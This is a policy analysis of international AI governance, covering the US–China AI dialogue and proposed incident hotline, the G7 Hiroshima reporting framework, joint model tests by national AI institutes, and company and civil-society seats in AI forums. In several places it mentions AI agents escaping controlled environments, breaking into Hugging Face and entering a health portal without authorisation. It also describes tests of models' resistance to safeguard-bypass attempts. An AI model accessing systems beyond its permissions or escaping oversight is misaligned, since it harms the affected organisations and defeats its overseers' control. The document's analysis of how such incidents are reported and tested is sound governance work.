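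The negotiators also left out issues they could not settle. Soviet officials wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, which the Americans refused, and the agreement did not cover submerged submarines. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters where Moscow said they had no right to be. Good procedures can prevent accidents, but they do not stop a government from deliberately starting a confrontation.

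Cyber security is a closer parallel to AI. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk-reduction centres, which exchange arms-control notices around the clock, for messages about serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message, but it was a protest about something Russia denied doing, and a channel built for accidents is not much help when one side believes the act was deliberate.

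China's record with such channels is worse. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. The two defence ministries opened a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence chiefs and Beijing declined. Chinese officials have tended to think crisis links make it safer for American forces to operate near China, while American officials see them as a way for both sides to avoid a war neither wants. A hotline for AI could run into the same disagreement.

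### The record from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The two sides discussed the risks of advanced AI, but the Americans also raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on it. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

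The next result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, so Xi's agreement made China the fourth of the five recognised nuclear powers to do so. Xi probably gave up little, as neither country was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. But the agreement concerned one specific decision, and both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting.

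The Standard reported that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump met in Beijing and agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue. At the time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under Trump.

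Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the AI talks in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations in New York. The dialogue is part of the trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that, before the leaders met, Bessent said the two sides wanted an emergency hotline and a common view of dangers such as runaway agents.

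Putting AI under the trade talks is practical because Bessent and He already meet often and can reach their presidents, but it also ties AI safety to everything else they discuss. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent was therefore in charge of building trust over AI while also helping to tighten the restrictions that China most resents. The two navies had no such conflict when they discussed collisions.

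The Washington summit then formalized the September conversation. The summit's text on the dialogue and the incident channel is very short. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but CBS News reported that China's one-page statement gave few details about it.

### Shenzhen and the missing exchange

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in control. He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

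Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation that would suppress AI.

Bessent announced something more definite on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different rules. For example, many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would be too slow. Such a gun arguably breaks the first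 rule, but the second hardly applies to it.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the related question of whether a commander would satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has answered this question or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

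The Chinese account of Shenzhen did not mention limits on military systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Two months earlier in Washington, Xi had called for AI development that was "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). China's public wording did not change, though it may have accepted the military rule in private.

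It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. In September, the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that the exchange was probably the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, it took place and produced the "minimum guardrails" and the military understanding. But the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and were settling its agenda and participants. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a picture caption in a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin also still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

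By 5 December there seemed to be no public account of a meeting on the 27th. Officials may have met without announcing it, or postponed the meeting until Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December. By then, neither government had announced a working alert channel, an agreed definition or a shared test.

### Comparing the two governments' accounts

The September texts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. The governments' accounts diverged when each described the arrangement on its own.

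| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Stated purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Expected work | Testing before release, human judgement, alerts | Not listed in the official summary |
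| Military use | Human involvement; no autonomy for major actions | AI under human control; no mention of military limits |

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's text the next day did not use it. It is a bad sign that the two accounts differ even on terminology. A reluctant official could also later take the term literally and say that the channel did not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they were not superintelligent.

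The best public guide to Chinese priorities is a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations told the account that the two sides had very little time in September, so they planned to take up specific problems in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the commentary's list of possible subjects: grading risks, deciding which incidents to report and how fast, and giving China and other countries a fuller part in the discussion. The commentary also called for consequences if a side fails to report.

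Bessent's list has more about testing, and the Chinese commentary has more about reporting duties and other countries. Both cover alerts, so the channel is what the two governments are most likely to finish.

### What an alert would require

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side must do after an alert. Those gaps would matter if, for example, AI agents being tested at an American company escaped their controlled environment on a Saturday night and started copying files from a Chinese hospital.

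Before a government can report an AI incident over a hotline, the company involved has to notice the incident and tell the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, with a much shorter limit when lives are in danger. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a regulator studying a failure, but it is too long to be useful for a hotline.

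Next, an official in Washington has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to send an alert. Triolo thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would send the alert when the agents got in if it followed Triolo's test, but it might wait until the hospital stopped working if it followed Chan's. By then, Chinese officials would probably have found the agents on their own.

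Chinese officials then have to receive, understand and believe the message. An example with invented numbers shows why believing it is difficult. Before the message arrives, the officials think there is a 40% chance that the intrusion is an accident and a 60% chance that it is an attack. They expect Washington to send a notice in 90% of accidents and to send a false one as cover in 30% of attacks.

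If a notice arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 40% to (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the Americans are lying. If the notice must also include details that Chinese engineers can check, such as a working method of shutting the agents down, an attacker would be much less willing to send one. False notices might then fall from 30% to 5% of attacks, which would raise the probability of an accident to about 92% when a notice arrives.

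If no notice arrives under the first set of assumptions, the probability of an accident drops from 40% to about 9%, because Washington usually reports accidents. So a channel can make things worse when a company is slow to tell its government about an accident, because Washington's silence, which meant very little before the channel existed, now suggests that the incident was not an accident.

The two governments would also have to decide what happens after the message is delivered. The recipient might have to wait before retaliating, or the sender might have to provide a fuller report within a few days. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information, so the governments would have to limit how each side used what it learned. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have anything involving nuclear command systems sent quickly to both leaders.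 She also distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and the two probably need different people to handle them.

A two-country channel also leaves out other affected countries. The health portal that OpenAI's model entered was in Australia, which has no part in the arrangement. Even if the dialogue worked perfectly, Australia would still have to rely on the company or on its separate ties with Washington.

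### The sceptics and their critics

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, argued that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so both have reason to conceal what they know. Trump's refusal to "open it up" fits this view, as do the chip restrictions that the United States announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China's habit of ignoring calls when they would be most useful.

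The talks could also become a substitute for action. Their stated purpose has moved from keeping models away from non-state actors in May, to runaway agents and a hotline in September, to testing methods and military decisions in November. Each subject was worth discussing, but officials have moved on from each one without publishing a result. Leaders can keep announcing a dialogue without having to put a hotline into operation.

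Supporters mostly accept that the results will be small. Chan thought an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely" and suggested that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". McGuire himself said that dialogue could help the two governments understand the dangers and build some confidence. Chan also used one of the sceptics' points to argue for talks, saying that Trump may find it easier to approve them because he is confident that America is ahead.

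The agreement on incidents at sea helps the supporters' case more than the nuclear glossary does. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile as the United States and China are now, and neither gave up ships or secrets to stop the collisions. But both navies already knew what they needed to prevent, because they had experienced several years of collisions. No AI system is publicly known to have caused that kind of crisis between Washington and Beijing, so officials have to base their rules on accidents that happened to others.

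The United States and China could test an AI channel before they agree on much else. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour, and the Americans at one time sent passages from Mark Twain. An AI channel could begin with a named office in each capital and a daily test message, which would expose no secrets. If either government stopped replying, the other would find out before it needed the channel in a crisis.

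## AI forums of allied governments: the G7 process and the network of testing institutes

Allies should find it much easier than rivals to warn each other about dangerous AI systems and to compare testing methods. Since 2023 they have tried two main approaches. In the G7's Hiroshima process, governments ask companies to report on their own safety practices. In the network of AI safety and security institutes, government scientists test models together. Both have produced more than the US–China dialogue, but neither gives a government a reliable way to learn what is wrong with an ally's most advanced models.

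### From a code of conduct to company reports

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to work out a common approach to generative AI, which produces text and images. That October the leaders endorsed eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after they release a model, publish its abilities and limits, guard it against theft and share information about incidents.

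Outsiders had no easy way to find out what the companies had decided, so during Italy's G7 presidency in 2024 the OECD designed a questionnaire with input from companies, academics and civil-society groups. Developers fill it in themselves and the OECD publishes the answers. This "reporting framework" formally opened in February 2025, and 19 organisations published reports that April, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The total reached 25 companies in the first year, which *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, in the French business magazine Alliancy, calls a modest result for a project of the leading advanced economies.

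The OECD launched a simpler version of the Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire in May 2026. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reported that more than 50 companies had already promised to complete it. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published answers to the new version, and more may follow because there is no deadline. Seven of the 31 are Japanese, the same number as in the first round, so the growth came from other countries.

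Comparing the reports is harder than collecting them. In September 2025 the OECD analysed the early ones, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. WAM's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) says that many developers were using more sophisticated tests, and that larger technology companies tended to be further ahead, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. Apart from some large firms, few made much use of watermarks and similar ways of marking AI-generated content. Findings like these show how common a practice is, but not whether one company's tests are stricter than another's.

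The 2026 version of the questionnaire has more closed questions, Alliancy reported, which makes the answers easier to compare. But closed questions could also hide differences in how thoroughly developers test their models. Suppose two developers both report that they check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One pays forty biologists to spend a month testing this, while the other runs a set of multiple-choice questions overnight. A patient reader might spot the difference if both had to describe their tests in writing, but not if both only had to tick a box.

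The new version also has different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI, which should help readers compare similar companies. Its other main purpose is to attract smaller firms. If it succeeds, the number of reports will become a worse guide to progress on frontier AI, because a small software company's report contains no information about OpenAI's next model. The scheme also has no equivalent of the visits FATF reviewers make to check what a government has told them.

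### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

The Hiroshima process also has many supporters outside the G7. The Friends Group, which began in May 2024, is a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the process. Its members at first exchanged information online, then met in person for the first time in Tokyo in February 2025. The participants were government officials, according to *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. AI developers were there to show their work. A separate Partners' Community for companies, international organisations and other bodies began the same month.

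By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 countries and regions, and the Partners' Community had 38 organisations. The Friends Group grew to 70 in August, and the Partners' Community to 52 in October. The partners seem keener than the Friends. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 32 of the 38 partner organisations and 34 of the 66 Friends at the March meeting in Tokyo. Nine countries sent ministers.

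Only governments can join the Friends Group, which issued the meeting's main product, an action plan for 2026, in its own name. Partners can attend, speak in the discussions and lead projects under the plan. They are more than observers, since each apparently wrote its own entry in the plan. But every project is voluntary, so a partner can hold a seminar without the governments' consent and the governments can't use the plan to compel a partner to act.

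Many of the companies' entries in the plan published by the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describe work the companies were already doing. Anthropic lists its website on model safety and its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. Autodesk, which makes design software, lists more than 40 "transparency cards" about AI features in its products. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea plans to compare the reporting framework with the way schools govern themselves. One of the few entries about frontier AI comes from SaferAI, a European non-profit that planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society.

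Partners seem to have their own tier, the Partners' Community, so that companies and international organisations can teach governments without turning a group of countries into a multistakeholder forum. Many countries in the Friends Group have few specialists and need this teaching. In the action plan, 10 of the 13 organisers of seminars on AI governance are partners, and the other three are government bodies. Official descriptions say that partners support the governments' work but don't explain why they needed a separate tier, so this reason is inferred from the action plan.

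The Friends Group is a reasonable way to spread the G7's vocabulary to countries that had no part in writing the code. It is much less useful to a government worried about a particular frontier model, because joining doesn't give that government access to the model or the right to see its developer's test results.

### Comparing risk frameworks

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, wanted the members to work together more closely on those questions. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* reported that the digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and produced a relatively cautious declaration. The main dispute with the United States was over AI's energy use, and Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, admitted that strong American action was a lot to hope for. On safety, the ministers acknowledged that AI systems can pose risks and promised a "pro-innovation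 approach" to them.

In their joint declaration, the G7 ministers praised the revised reporting framework and promised talks to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" (G7, 2026). The planned participants included the OECD and members of the institutes' network. In the mandate for these talks, the ministers did not ask for a common framework, set a deadline or require anyone to publish a comparison.

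Two weeks later, on 12 June, the United States gave its allies a strong reason to want more when it ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to stop foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide to comply, though it thought the order went further than the security concern warranted. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

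This dispute overshadowed the G7 summit in Évian on 15–17 June, where company chiefs joined the leaders for one session. G7 leaders had already held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, as Kirton (2026) pointed out in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, so the invitation was less novel than Tanner and colleagues suggested when they called it unprecedented. Every G7 country had the head of a leading AI company there. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, read this as a sign that none of the other members wanted to depend on the United States.

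Sam Altman of OpenAI used the session to ask for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of AI's risks. Médias24's *Sam Altman (OpenAI) au G7* reported that Altman's colleague Chris Lehane told reporters the G7 members and their five guest countries were converging on the idea, and that the United States was in favour. The public account of the governments' views therefore came from an executive of the company that had asked for the forum.

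The leaders agreed to share data and to develop impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, according to Bitter. They assigned the financial risks of AI to finance officials but did not create a body to compare the developers' frameworks.

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The board would evaluate models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and regulators monitor risks to the global financial system. The comparison makes the proposal sound somewhat stronger than it is, because the Financial Stability Board coordinates authorities that already have legal power over banks.

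### The October meeting and the missing group

The G7's digital ministers met again, online, on 20 October. Only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the session on AI security, which discussed how to assess frontier models. Five invited countries, including South Korea and Kenya, joined only for a session on protecting young people online, although those two are founding members of the institutes' network and had helped to develop joint tests.

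They discussed reporting incidents quickly, measures developers could take before releasing a model, and common methods of assessing risk. The meeting produced a statement by the French chair, without the joint approval that the May declaration had. Jiji Press nevertheless presented the meeting as an agreement to cooperate more closely. The chair's statement mentioned a dedicated high-level group as one option for improving coordination.

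The case for such a group is that no existing G7 channel would clearly be in charge of an AI incident that crossed borders and sectors. The chair's statement listed four channels, for digital policy, national cyber-security agencies, financial authorities and diplomats. If an AI agent broke into an Italian bank and then spread to a German hospital, all four might have a reason to discuss it.

Two weeks later, on 4 November (Molierac, 2026, *Souveraineté et emplois*), Le Hénanff explained to the French Senate why the group did not exist. She said she had used meetings in September and October to seek commitments to a group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States preferred its own approach, would not join the other six in a joint statement, and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. This account comes from UA.News'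 *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, which summarised a Politico Europe report. In the same article, an unnamed White House official called the French plan vaguely defined and expressed concern about unnecessary bureaucracy.

The complaint about vagueness may be fair, since the public descriptions of the plan don't specify which models the group would test, who would run the tests or what a government would have to disclose. But officials could have answered those questions in the group's terms of reference, and the United States doesn't appear to have proposed terms of its own.

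By early December there was no public sign that a standing group or contact group had been formed. France planned to raise the idea again that month, but it had little time left because the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. The other six members could form a group without the United States, but it would exclude the country where most of the leading AI developers are based. During the Évian summit, Fortune (2026) quoted Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the two leading AI powers leave the other G7 economies little room to drive events.

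The financial channel has made slightly more progress. On 16 October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) noted that nobody had announced a date. An exercise could at least show finance ministries whom to call in a crisis, which is the problem France wanted the high-level group to solve.

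Japan may not have minded the outcome much. 春夏冬 argued that the chair's preference for using existing work suits Japan, because Japan can bring along the process it started. A new institution would have reopened the competition over who designs and leads it.

### The network of testing institutes

The institutes' network began with a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, which ten countries and the European Union signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The statement was less ambitious than Le Hénanff's plan. The signatories wanted their testing methods to be compatible and said they might share information about models' abilities and risks, and about incidents, but the statement did not oblige them to do any of this.

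The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

Most members other than the European Commission have no legal power over developers, so they have to ask them for information. Some are large organisations with their own researchers, while others are small teams inside a ministry or a university. A shared testing method is especially useful to the small teams, which could not build a full set of tests alone.

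In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* presented these changes as part of a wider turn from safety to innovation and competition. That December the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

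The importance of the new name is easy to overstate. The name describes the network's joint tests quite accurately, and the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* gives the network's aim as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. The change probably made it easier for American officials to stay, but the new name leaves out what the measurements are for.

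### How a joint test works

The institutes choose one or more models and a risk to test them for. They then agree on a set of tasks, and testers who speak the relevant languages translate them. One institute may run the models for everyone, or several may run the same tasks separately. People, another AI model or both then score the answers, and the institutes try to work out why their scores differ.

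| Exercise | Leading institutes | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm in ten languages |
| Mid-2025 | Singapore, Britain | A mix of open and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks |

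The most useful lesson from the first exercise, a pilot, was that two institutes can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because they set it up differently. For example, a company may host a compressed version that is cheaper to run, or only one institute may tell the model to explain its reasoning. Institutes need to record these details to compare scores sensibly.

The second exercise covered ten languages and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The languages ranged from English and Mandarin, which have a lot of text for training models, to Kiswahili and Telugu, which have much less. The prompts tested whether the models protected privacy and intellectual property, refused to help with violent and non-violent crimes, and resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm.

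The institutes also found that an AI judge and human reviewers could score the same answer differently, and that the judge's reliability varied. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers in each of two languages, and 100 are unsafe in each. In the first language, the judge catches 80 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 45 safe ones, so the measured unsafe rate is 12.5%. In the second, it catches only 50 and wrongly flags 18, so the measured rate is 6.8%. The model appears almost twice as safe in the second language, although the true rate is 10% in both.

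Literal translation also caused problems. A question about stealing someone's American Social Security number, for instance, means little to most people in Kenya even in perfect Kiswahili. The institutes concluded that testers should adapt prompts to local circumstances and give human reviewers clearer instructions. Adapting prompts makes a test more realistic in each country but inevitably makes the versions less alike, so a difference in results between two languages may come partly from the questions.

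In the third exercise the institutes tested agents, which are harder to score because they take many steps and use other software. The institutes were more interested in how to run such tests than in which model did best. The way a test is run can greatly change its result. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice system on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will record a 10% success rate, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

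Both figures would be correct. The first better indicates the damage an agent might do by accident, and the second what a patient attacker could achieve with it. A regulator who saw only the two percentages might think one institute had made a mistake, or the institutes had tested different models. Testers also have to read the record of what an agent did, because an agent that refuses to commit fraud can otherwise get the same score as one that tries but fails because a tool is broken.

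These advances in method are more specific than anything in the G7's declarations. They are not yet a common standard, because agreeing on how to run a test does not settle how high a model may score before its developer has to add safeguards.

### What companies control

Anyone could already download the three models named in the first two exercises, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission to test them. This makes such models convenient for teaching and for comparing methods, but the tests came too late to influence the models' release.

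Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's help. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The institutes examined the models' abilities in biology, cyber security and software development, and published results that the rest of the network could read. The joint testing was much closer to what Le Hénanff later wanted from the G7, but it involved only two governments and depended on their agreements with the two companies.

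Developers also have much influence over the quality of a test. They decide whether an institute gets a few days or several weeks with a model, and whether it gets a version without the usual safeguards, which lets testers see what the model might do if someone removed them. An institute without legal powers can ask for more time or for such a version, but if the developer refuses, the institute has much the same access as a paying customer.

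Since June 2026 the institutes have also had to worry that governments could block their access to models. An order barring all foreign nationals from using a model would, unless it made an exception, prevent staff at the British or Japanese institute from testing it. The Straits Times reported that the leaders at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Such a scheme might help the institutes, but its main stated purpose was to strengthen cyber defences. It would also leave the US government to decide which allies could examine American models.

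### After Washington changed course

The Hiroshima process survived the change of American president in 2025 fairly well. The United States joined the 2026 declaration that praised the reporting framework, and American companies such as Anthropic still support the process. This is not very surprising, because the framework requires nothing of the American government. Companies fill in the questionnaire voluntarily, and they and the OECD bear most of the burden.

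The network lost more, because it lost the help of the American institute, the one closest to most frontier developers. That institute helped to lead the first joint test, but the published reports on the second and third list Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea as participants, and not the United States. The other members carried on competently, and Singapore took on much of the work.

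American policy has since moved back toward testing, though mainly within the United States. The presidential order of June 2026 and the American institute's agreements with developers put the government in a better position to share findings than when it chaired the network in 2024. But a few months after the order, the government turned down the G7 group that would have asked it to share them.

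In November France turned to the governments and companies willing to sign the Paris declaration. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), recognises that the network can help make test methods and results easier to compare. The signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The network could start with a small set of tests that every institute runs with the same settings and number of attempts. It could do that without American approval, but it would still need the companies' help to test their models before release.

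## What industry and civil-society seats add and what they cost

The arguments for and against seating companies differ from those for and against seating civil-society groups. Public institutes need a developer's help to test a model before release, so governments have a practical reason to offer companies a seat. Civil-society groups have no models to withhold. They argue instead that they know how AI affects people whom officials rarely meet, and that somebody should be watching when governments and companies negotiate. UN documents tend to call both "stakeholders". The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) objects to this because civil-society groups don't have the same power or access as other non-state participants.

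### Company seats

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand" (quoted in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*). Companies conclude that they should be included in the discussions. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked for industry to take part in the UN Global Dialogue "on equal footing with governments".

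The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals offers some support for industry seats. Its member governments set up technical panels on which industry engineers helped to judge which uses of the chemicals had workable substitutes, and then tightened the limits several times. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the panels much of the credit. But the engineers only advised the governments, which made the decisions, so this example supports consulting company staff more than giving companies a seat. Many of the engineers' employers were also selling or adopting the substitutes. An AI developer has less reason to describe a flaw in its next model in front of its competitors, and having a seat doesn't oblige it to do so.

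A second claim is that companies are more likely to keep promises they have made themselves. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish risk-management frameworks, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated one. That is a better record than most voluntary commitments have. However, the EU was introducing legal duties for developers at the same time, which gave companies another reason to write frameworks. The companies in Seoul also signed their own document, and they did not need a part in the ministers' declaration to do that.

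The main drawback of giving companies seats is that they may block decisions, and how easily they can do so depends on the forum's decision rules. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has seated employers since 1919. Each country sends four voting delegates to its annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and a new convention needs two-thirds of the votes. Employers hold a quarter of the votes, so they cannot block a convention alone, and the ILO has adopted more than 190. But one of the conference's committees needs employers and workers to agree on which countries' violations it will examine. In 2012 the employers held up the list in a dispute over the right to strike, and the committee examined no individual cases that year.

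Most AI forums work by consensus, so every company with a seat would have a veto. A possible compromise is "consensus minus one", in which a single objector can't block a decision. Governments use this rule to approve country assessments under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, according to IPS Journal. But if developers had seats, two of them could still block a text by objecting together.

Companies could also use a seat to shape what the forum considers dangerous. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises a meeting whose participants worried that a few developers dominate the discussion of acceptable risk, while the public lives with the consequences. Excluding companies does not remove this problem, since large banks influenced the Basel rules without a seat. A seat might even help if the forum keeps a record of each company's position.

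Governments have occasionally gone to the other extreme, as in the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty, which requires them to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. A similar rule would make little sense for AI as a whole, because governments want the technology and need developers' help to test it. It would make more sense for a single decision, such as how much a model may help with a biological weapon before its developer must withhold the model. The developer can explain the test results and then leave the room while governments set the limit.

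Giving industry seats also makes confidentiality harder to protect. A developer with a seat would hear about its rivals' accidents and about rules that governments were still considering, and both kinds of information are commercially valuable. Officials also leak, as the Council of Europe's drafting group found, but they seldom compete with the companies whose secrets they hear.

Joint decisions can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose governments and developers agree on a safety limit, and a model that meets it shuts down a hospital. The developer can say governments approved the limit, and ministers can say they relied on the developer's expertise. If governments alone set the limit after consulting the developer, voters at least know who is responsible for it.

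### Civil-society seats

Civil-society groups offer a different kind of information. *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues that excluded groups know about harms, including some from particular corporate practices. A developer can test how often its model gives wrong answers, but it is less likely to hear from a family that lost a welfare payment because an agency relied on one of those answers.

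Some evidence suggests that international bodies consider such knowledge. In *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), Jonas Tallberg and colleagues surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations active in five international bodies and found that they gained influence mainly by trading information for access. Organisations are not neutral judges of their own influence, which weakens this evidence, though the researchers also interviewed officials.

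The better argument for including civil society is probably that it scrutinises governments. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information and public participation, members of the public can complain to a compliance committee that a government has broken the rules. They have sent it well over a hundred complaints, while governments have brought only a handful against each other. A government that accuses a neighbour may soon need that neighbour's vote, a problem campaign groups don't have. The right to complain also gives outsiders real power without letting them help write the treaty.

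Environmental groups took an unusually active part in negotiating the Aarhus Convention, and governments still finished in about two years. The Council of Europe took roughly as long over its AI convention, with civil society shut out of the drafting group. Governments often fear that more participants will slow them down. Two treaties on different subjects can't settle whether this is true, but they suggest that disagreement between governments matters more than the number of participants.

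Leaks are a more reasonable worry. Campaigners provided legitimate scrutiny when they listed the provisions that governments had deleted from the autonomous-weapons text in September 2026, but a delegate who had traded away one of those provisions in confidence might have called the list a leak.

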